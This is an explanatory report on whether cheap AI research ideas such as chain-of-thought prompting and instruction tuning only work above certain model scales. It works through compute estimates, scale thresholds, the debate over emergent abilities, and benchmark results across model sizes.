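# Do cheap AI ideas depend on expensive scale?

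## The claim and what would test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved because developers used far more computing power and because researchers found better ways to build, train and use the models. Computing power is expensive, but the better methods often cost little to try. Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers takes a few lines of text, and rewarding it for correct answers takes a set of problems and a program that checks the solutions. Both ideas brought large gains, and in hindsight they look simple enough that people ask why nobody used them sooner.

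AI developers spend very large sums on compute (computing power). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending and hardware, reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It puts total 2025 spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Much of the industry's money also pays for exploration. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. But *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson,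 Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of techniques that developers add after a model's main training, found that most of them improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically for under 1% of the original training cost.

This affects how smooth we should expect AI progress to be. If well-funded organisations search hard, they should find easy gains soon after those gains become available, much as traders in an efficient market leave few easy profits. Capabilities should then rise as a fairly steady return on investment. A cheap idea that turns up years late and brings a large gain seems to contradict this. It suggests that other large gains may be going unnoticed, and that capabilities could jump when somebody finds one. The claim to test is that the idea would not have worked any earlier because the models it needs did not exist, which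 would resolve the contradiction.

### Models, compute and compute-equivalent gain

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The pretraining loss is the average error that remains. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

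Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. OPT-66B, a model from Meta, has 66 billion parameters and saw about 280 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 66 billion × 280 billion, or 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

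Davidson and colleagues compare ideas that help with different tasks by converting each improvement into training compute. They measure the performance of a model that uses the new idea and was trained with compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the idea would need to perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, they give figures for Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and beat OPT-66B, which took about seven times as much, on question-answering benchmarks. The gain from tools on those benchmarks is therefore at least 7. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning the tools didn't help, even though one of them was a translator. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to a particular task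 and pair of methods, and a gain of 7 on one benchmark is worth much less than training a model with seven times the compute.

A single ratio also doesn't show the model size at which it was measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, one experiment at any size is enough to find it. If f changes with C, the idea is scale-dependent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of an idea with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain would still be 2 if the idea were scale-independent, but might be 1,000 if it were scale-dependent.

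### Cheap to invent, cheap to apply, expensive to apply it to

People who call an idea cheap may have any of three costs in mind, and much of the puzzle comes from running them together.

This report measures what it takes to invent an idea by the compute used in the experiments that established it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added this up for 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two families of openly available models. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the compute used to train OPT-66B. Half of the 36 took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and nine took almost none. These figures count only the experiments in each published paper. They leave out failed attempts, earlier work the idea built on, and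 later full-scale trials that confirmed it, so researchers used more compute than the figures show. Barnett also notes that a team trying to save compute might have needed less.

Applying an idea also takes compute, some of it once and some at every use. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer's extra training took about 0.1% of the compute used for the original training. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer, needs no extra training, but the model writes more text and may use up to ten times as much compute per answer.

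Davidson and colleagues report that, on two sets of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did, a gain of about 9. The prompting required no further training, but it relied on a model that Google had already trained on 780 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula above. Barnett's low figures show that a small budget was often enough to produce the first evidence for a pretraining idea. They do not settle whether cheap ideas depend on scale, because a technique applied after training might still not have worked on an earlier year's models.

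### Three ways to depend on scale

An idea can depend on scale because it fails on small models, because it helps models of all sizes but helps large ones more, or because it helps small models too little for anyone to notice. The table gives made-up gains for each case. A value below 1 means the new method does worse than the old one with the same compute.

| Form of dependence | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
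|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Growing gain | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Hidden gain | 1.05 | 1.3 | 5 |

The threshold is the scale below which an idea gives no benefit or does harm. Davidson and colleagues note that techniques added after training often start to work only once models are large enough. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check finds a model's own correct attempts and training rewards them, shows how this can happen. Forethought points out that rewarding successes works only if the model has some. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, about 81% of problems yield at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 2% do, and the model learns nothing from nearly all the computation. Forethought calls the evidence that RLVR depends on scale suggestive rather than conclusive,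 partly because nobody has cleanly measured how the gain from RLVR changes with compute.

The Transformer is the best-measured case of a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older design it displaced, in small models of up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target loss and about 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage was already clear at the low end of the range and grew from there.

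Hidden gains are harder to document because, by definition, the early experiments show little. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation may look modest in small trials, so that researchers cannot tell it from a minor tweak until they commit a lot of compute. Minor tweaks are common. Most of the individual changes to the Transformer that they tested gave gains of less than a factor of 2, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules (plans for how fast the parameters change during training) made a difference of under 5%. Differences in tuning can also easily hide a true gain of a factor of 1.1. For example, researchers long believed that a simple training algorithm called SGD was inherently worse for Transformers than another algorithm, Adam, until a later study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

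A late discovery is excusable only if the idea has a threshold or a hidden gain. An idea with a threshold fails below it, so a researcher who tries it there and drops it has made no mistake. An idea with a hidden gain works, but the experiments researchers can afford don't reveal it. A gain that grows with scale is no excuse, because if a method is already worth a factor of 3 on small models, anyone with a small model could have found it and had good reason to keep it. Its being worth a factor of 20 on a large model explains why it later became important, but not why nobody had it earlier.

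The difference between growing and hidden gains is a matter of degree, and it depends on how carefully people run their experiments. A group that runs each configuration only once will miss a gain of a factor of 1.3 that would be obvious if it repeated and tuned every run.

### What each reading predicts

An idea's lag is the time between the first model on which it would have worked and its discovery. Under normal sequencing, people find an idea soon after the models it needs exist, so lags should be short. A missed gain is an idea that would have worked on existing models at low cost but that nobody found or used for a long time. Its lag should be long, and it should work when someone tries it on the older models, which can be checked directly.

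Forethought gives a reason to expect short lags for scale-dependent ideas. It pictures these ideas as lying in pools that open up as compute grows. Further growth then makes them easier to find, because a new method has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a larger gain lets it win even when the first implementation is poor. A clumsy Transformer might today beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and nobody would overlook either. If this is right, a gain that grows with compute should be especially hard to miss for long, and a long lag for such an idea would be strong evidence against normal sequencing. Small constant gains could go unnoticed much longer, so a long lag for one of them would be only weak evidence about the industry.

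Measuring a lag requires a start date. For an idea with a threshold, the lag starts with the first model above the threshold or, more fairly, the first such model that outside researchers could use. For a hidden gain in pretraining, it starts later, when people could afford to train several sufficiently large models side by side and compare them. The threshold is usually a rough estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimated threshold shifts the lag by about 20 months, so a difference of a few months between two ideas means very little.

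The stronger test is to try the idea on actual old models. A small model from 2025 is a poor substitute for one from 2020, because its training text is probably better. Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of the measured progress in software is really progress in data quality. If so, some apparent compute thresholds may be data thresholds. The trial should also use only what people had at the time. If it relies on worked examples that a much stronger model wrote, success shows that the old model could learn the idea, but not that anyone could have taught it then. Failure is also ambiguous, because the idea might have worked with better settings.

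There is also a bias in which ideas anyone gets to examine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development, first write down an extreme version of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows as well. In such a world, many good ideas would look worthless when first tried, and normal sequencing would follow almost automatically. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the historical record also fits another explanation. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected to have large models. Researchers who are short of compute have little incentive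 to look for ideas that need more of it, and no way to test them. Under a lasting shortage, the field might have found methods that make better use of small training runs. If so, short lags among the well-known ideas would show that researchers quickly found what they were looking for, but would not rule out further improvements to small models.

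## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting is among the cheapest ideas to try, and its benefits show a clear threshold in model size. Wei, Wang and colleagues named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and tested it on a wide range of model sizes at Google. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-3 had noticed the effect informally in 2020.

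### Eight worked examples

People usually prompted a base model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then a new question, which the model answered by continuing the pattern. Wei and colleagues added the working between each example question and its answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11. Theirs first showed that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 with the ordinary prompt, but with the worked example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

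Wei et al. (2022) wrote eight examples by hand, each showing the reasoning steps that lead to the answer, and used them on four of their five sets of math word problems without training any model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems that take several steps each, the examples raised the score of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on such problems and paired with a second model that scored its solutions.

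The table shows GSM8K scores for the three model families they tested at several sizes: GPT-3 and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. The rows are in order of training compute, as reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP, approximate) | GSM8K, answer only (%) | GSM8K, chain of thought (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 422M | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
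| GPT-3 350M | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA 2B | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| LaMDA 8B | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| PaLM 8B | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| LaMDA 68B | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
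| LaMDA 137B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

All seven models below 4 × 10²² FLOP did worse with the worked examples, and all five above 10²³ did better. Wei and colleagues say the examples helped only at around 100 billion parameters and hurt most models under 10 billion. Both figures are rough. PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion parameters, while the score of Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2 barely moved, from 4.1% to 4.4%. The small models lost only a point or two on GSM8K because their scores were already just a few points above zero.

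Above the threshold, compute is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. LaMDA 137B took more compute than PaLM 62B or GPT-3 175B and gained much less than either. OpenAI had presumably trained the tested versions of GPT-3 further to follow instructions, so their jump from 15.6% to 46.9% may not exactly match what the original 2020 model would have done.

The threshold also depends on the task. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, but raised it from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 55.1% to 75.2% on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible. A researcher with only this model could have concluded that the method worked or that it didn't, depending on which benchmark they tried first.

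Finding a prompt that worked on GSM8K took no special skill. LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% without a chain of thought and 14.3% with the original solutions to eight example questions. When two of the co-authors independently wrote their own solutions to the same questions, the model scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training set, which had solutions by crowd workers, it scored about 12.6%. Finding a working prompt was harder for other tasks. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members failed to write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

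### Why the chain fails on small models

A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a six-step problem immediately, it must fit all six steps into the computation for the first token of the answer. If it writes the steps down, each result becomes part of the input for the next step.

Wei and colleagues used LaMDA 137B to test rival explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting helps. To test whether the model benefits just from writing more tokens, they had it write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation the problem needed. It scored 6.4%, no better than answering directly. To test whether the worked examples only help the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it give its reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. When it wrote only the equation before answering, it scored 5.4%. The gain therefore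 seems to come from working through the problem in words before the answer.

But every written step is another opportunity for a mistake. A toy model shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose a problem takes n steps, and the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole chain is then right with probability

P = qⁿ

If a model has an independent chance q of getting each step right, its chance of getting all n steps right is qⁿ. With six steps, that chance is 12% when q = 0.70 and 74% when q = 0.95. If the model's chance of answering correctly without a chain is d, the chain helps only if qⁿ > d, or equivalently q > d^(1/n).

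We can work backwards from PaLM's scores to see what this would mean. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026), a study of current models, notes that GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. In the table, we assume that they all take six.

| PaLM model | q implied by its score with a chain | q needed to match its score without one |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 62B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
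| 540B | 0.91 | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, the 8-billion-parameter model was just below the point where a chain starts to help. A rise in q from 0.59 to 0.82 then changed the chain's effect from slightly lowering the score to tripling it. The toy model also predicts that a chain will do little for one-step problems, where q¹ is just q and the language model could just as well give the answer directly. As predicted, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without a chain, while on MultiArith a chain raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

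Real mistakes are not independent, and many are not slips in carrying out a step. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong chains from PaLM 62B and found that 20 misread the problem and 18 left out a step. The other seven had errors such as repetition, invented facts and mixed-up symbols. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of the errors in all three groups. In one problem, a four-foot wire is cut into six-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied four by six and got 24 pieces, while the larger one converted four feet to 48 inches and got 8. The toy model counts all of this as a higher q, although several different abilities had to improve, among them understanding the question and planning the solution.

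Small models also often repeated themselves or strayed from the question without stating an answer the scoring program could read, a problem that has little to do with arithmetic. This probably explains some of the larger drops in accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, though guessing should get about half right.

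An older result shows that the scale threshold applies to prompting for intermediate steps, not to the steps themselves. Kurtulush recalls an experiment that OpenAI published with GSM8K in 2021, in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when trained on full solutions but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. Written steps therefore already helped a lot at that size, but a model that small could not learn to reason in steps reliably from eight examples in a prompt. Training on intermediate steps, as in the scratchpad method, lowers the scale at which they help.

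### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they extend the term to techniques that only help above a certain scale, such as chain of thought. Among their dozens of examples, three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and chain of thought overtook ordinary prompting at about 10²³ FLOP. Their central claim is that performance on such tasks stays near chance as models grow and then climbs well above it, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from small models.

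Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the jump comes from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α, with c a constant and α negative. The chance of getting a single token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also rises smoothly. If the benchmark gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, the score is roughly p^L. This is the toy model again, with tokens in place of reasoning steps. For a five-digit sum, p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give scores of 3%, 17% and 59%, which looks like a take-off. Counting the average number of wrong digits instead gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens aren't really independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape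 of the published curves.

They checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits, performance improved steadily instead of jumping suddenly. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that two metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities people had labelled emergent. One metric requires an exact match with the correct text. The other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise.

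Critics have questioned both the statistics and the conclusion. The BIG-Bench analysis identifies emergent abilities partly by a score that divides the total rise in performance by the typical step from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of four models that reach 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the score is 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence even though performance jumps 70 points between the last two models.

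Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran more direct experiments in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. The three sizes fell on the same curve, so models with the same loss did equally well, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, including GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

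They then repeated the measurement with smooth metrics on two multiple-choice exams. The probability the models gave the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, improved before that point, but it was still no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving each of four options equal probability. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. This weakens one of the arguments from Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found that sudden gains in LaMDA disappeared under the Brier score.

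There is less evidence for chain of thought itself. Du and colleagues tried the smooth metrics only on the exams and ran GSM8K only with a chain, so they found where models begin to solve the problems, not where the chain begins to help. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their own text and tokens, and a model with different training data could reach the same threshold at a different loss. Still, loss seems a better guide than parameters or compute when the training text is the same, because it reflects both the size of the model and how much of that text it was trained on.

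### Whether a smooth curve removes the threshold

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right and q rises smoothly with scale, there is still a scale below which qⁿ is less than d and above which it is greater. PaLM crossed this threshold on GSM8K somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters. A finer metric would not have given anyone using the 8-billion-parameter model more correct answers. A threshold in this sense is the point where two curves cross, so it can exist even when both curves are smooth.

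The choice of metric could have changed what people expected. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the mirage argument this way, as a claim that the right metric makes progress predictable, without implying that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Someone who had graded the individual steps written by small models, and had seen them improve with size, might have guessed that chains would soon help. In the PaLM example, they would have found q at 0.59 when they needed 0.60. Judged only by the overall score of 4.1% against 4.9%, the idea looks like a failure.

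The threshold explains why the prompt was useless on small models, but it is a weaker excuse for dismissing the idea on that basis. How much weaker depends on whether the underlying ability improves smoothly, which remains open. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses the warning about all-or-nothing scores by using continuous measures of what happens inside the model, and still reports abrupt changes during the training of small models.

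### The threshold since 2022

Models under 10 billion parameters now gain as much from a chain of thought as the largest models of 2022 did, and often more. Kurtulush tested three openly available models on 800 GSM8K problems each, once with a 32-token limit, which leaves no room for working, and once with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. With the higher limit, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 91.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. All the tests together cost under $5.

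The 32-token limit makes the contrast larger than a change of prompt normally would. These models have had instruction tuning (further training on many tasks phrased as instructions), and many such models write out their steps without being asked. The experiment therefore measures how much the models depend on a chain, and on GSM8K they depend on it almost completely. It also confirms that a chain helps only on some kinds of task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a set of science questions, the chain added between 0 and 5 points. Kurtulush notes that the models may have seen some of these questions in training, in which case they could have recalled the answers without a chain.

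On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, reasoning before answering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 28.7 points but raised the 32-billion-parameter version's by 23.2. This seems to fit the older idea that chain-of-thought prompting helps only above a certain model size. Size can't be the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.1 points, and the test is small, with 164 problems. Still, the results suggest that a model can be large enough to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting in arithmetic but too small to benefit from it in programming.

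Even smaller models do well at arithmetic. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists GSM8K scores of 64.1% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and 84.8% for a specialised mathematics model of the same size. PaLM 540B, with 360 times as many parameters, scored 56.9% two years earlier.

Most models no longer need the eight worked examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave every model the instruction "Please reason step by step" and tested whether adding examples helped further on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark. It generally did not for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters or more. Even replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most cases, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples. Examples written by much stronger models also helped little or not at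 all.

At first the examples seemed to help because of how answers were scored. A common scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, but the models were instructed to put their answer in a box. Models that saw examples copied a format the program could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, the plain instruction did at least as well almost everywhere. Some of the early small-model failures may be partly due to similar problems, since unreadable answers were common there too.

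Llama-3.2-1B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B, were exceptions and still benefited from examples. The two older models each have more than four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which needed no examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned patterns of reasoning in pretraining and instruction tuning that the older ones have to copy from the prompt.

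Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to write a long chain before every answer, so a prompt that asks for one should add little. With ordinary models, the prompt can also add little because the task is too hard. *QuantumBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems in quantum science, tested a step-by-step instruction on ten non-reasoning models and found mostly limited gains. Its explanation is that prompting can't make up for missing ability, which is what the toy model predicts when q is low. The gains may also have been limited partly because some of the models were already reasoning step by step.

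### Small in parameters, large in compute

The threshold may have fallen much less in training compute than in parameters, where it appears to have dropped from around 100 billion to one or two billion. In 2022 the two measures were hard to separate because compute rose in proportion to parameters within each model family. All three PaLM models were trained on 780 billion tokens, and all the GPT-3 models on 300 billion. Developers have since trained small models on far more text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion pretraining tokens for the series. If every size was trained on all of them, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the Qwen figures below.

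| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ |
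| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen2.5-0.5B has a sixteenth of the parameters of PaLM 8B but probably took more compute to train. Qwen2.5-7B probably took more than twice as much as GPT-3 175B. In the 2022 results, chain-of-thought prompting began to help between 3.7 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B take little compute to run, but both were trained with more than that range, so their success with chain-of-thought prompting isn't evidence that the threshold has fallen.

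Du and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained their models on the same corpus. They trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none clearly began to solve the problems in GSM8K. The one that used the most compute could have taken at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Their 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and it started to solve the problems once its loss had fallen far enough. The improvement at 6 billion parameters came from training on six times as much text.

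Compute doesn't explain everything either. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with less than a third as much compute as PaLM 540B, but scored 91% on GSM8K to PaLM's 57%. Better training text and additional training after pretraining presumably account for much of the difference, along with any test problems included in the newer data. Wei, Tay and colleagues warned in 2022 that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and could fall as training data improved.

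The models of the time matter more than Qwen2.5 for dating the idea. According to the 2022 figures, GPT-3 175B was the first model in the comparison to pass the compute threshold, in 2020. The next size down, with 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, was below it. Anyone who tried worked examples on GSM8K-style problems before 2020 would most likely have seen them fail.

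## Instruction tuning and scratchpads

In 2021, researchers at Google tried two ways of improving a base model by training it a little further. Instruction tuning made small models worse and seemed to need about 68 billion parameters to help, but other groups soon got gains from it in models a hundred times smaller. Scratchpads, which teach a model to write out the steps of a calculation, worked from about 40 million parameters.

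### The FLAN experiment

A base model continues text, so it often responds badly to a bare instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested whether training a model on some instructions would help it follow others. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets, putting the task into plain words, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. They then fine-tuned (trained further) the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on the combined data and called the result FLAN.

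To avoid testing FLAN on tasks it had already practised, the researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks and trained a separate copy for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out. For example, the copy tested on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had seen no entailment problems during tuning. Given an instruction but no worked examples (zero-shot use), FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The tuning used about 250 million tokens, which by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of LaMDA's original training compute.

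They then tuned LaMDA models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on seven clusters, and tested them on entailment, commonsense reasoning and answering factual questions from memory. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on these unseen tasks and made the three smaller ones worse. LaMDA 68B took nearly twenty times as much compute to train as LaMDA 8B (about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP), and tuning could start to help anywhere between those two scales.

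Wei and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a small model uses up its capacity on the 40 or so training tasks and has none left for new ones, while a larger model also has room to learn how to follow instructions in general. They also mention earlier work that fits this explanation poorly, in which BART, a model with 140 million parameters, showed promising results on unseen tasks after researchers tuned it on instructions with examples.

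### Smaller models that gained

A month after FLAN, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that nearly the same method worked on the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an openly available Google model. Their tuned model, T0, beat the untuned T5 on all 11 datasets from four kinds of task they had left out of training. T0 has a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3 but matched or beat it on nine of those datasets. The tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version of T5.

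T0 is weaker evidence against a threshold in compute than against one in parameters. T5 11B took about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, more than the LaMDA model that got worse and less than the one that improved. If the 3-billion-parameter T5 saw as much text, it took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than LaMDA 8B. T0 alone is therefore consistent with a compute threshold just above that of LaMDA 8B.

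Results from smaller models rule that out. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tuned the BLOOM models, which range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Even the smallest improved on unseen tasks, though by the usual formula training it took only about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth as much as LaMDA 8B. The gain grew considerably with size.

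The gains on small models can be narrow. *OPT-IML* (2022) reports that tuning raised the zero-shot average of Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT on 14 tasks from 54.4% to 56.9%. Two entailment datasets account for the entire gain, and the other 12 tasks fell by about 0.2 points on average. Tuning didn't help when the prompt included worked examples. FLAN had shown a similar pattern at 137 billion parameters. Its gains were large on entailment, but there was little or none on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing.

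Google released the Flan-T5 models in 2022, extending the method to 1,836 tasks and to models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several sets of instructions and tested each version on the MMLU exam, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Instruction data | MMLU, zero-shot (%) | MMLU, with examples (%) |
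|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B | Original FLAN data, 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| T5 3B | Full prompt collection behind T0 | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| T5 3B | Flan-T5 data, 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| OPT-IML-Max 175B | About 2,000 tasks | 49.1 | 47.1 |

With the best data, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than an instruction-tuned model 58 times its size. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters had all benefited from instruction tuning. There may still be a size below which it stops helping. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tuned very small models trained on deliberately limited text, and found some benefit after further training on each task but no clear benefit zero-shot.

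### What was wrong with the first recipe

The number of tasks can't explain why T0 succeeded where the smaller FLAN models failed, since T0 trained on 39 datasets and the FLAN size experiment used about 40 tasks. Limited model capacity also looks doubtful as an explanation. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks, and only the 80-million-parameter model stopped improving on MMLU before it reached the full set. If a model with 250 million parameters can keep benefiting from more than a thousand tasks, 40 tasks should not fill the capacity of one with 8 billion. Capacity did seem to matter for the tasks the models trained on. Scores on those tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped, though less in the larger models.

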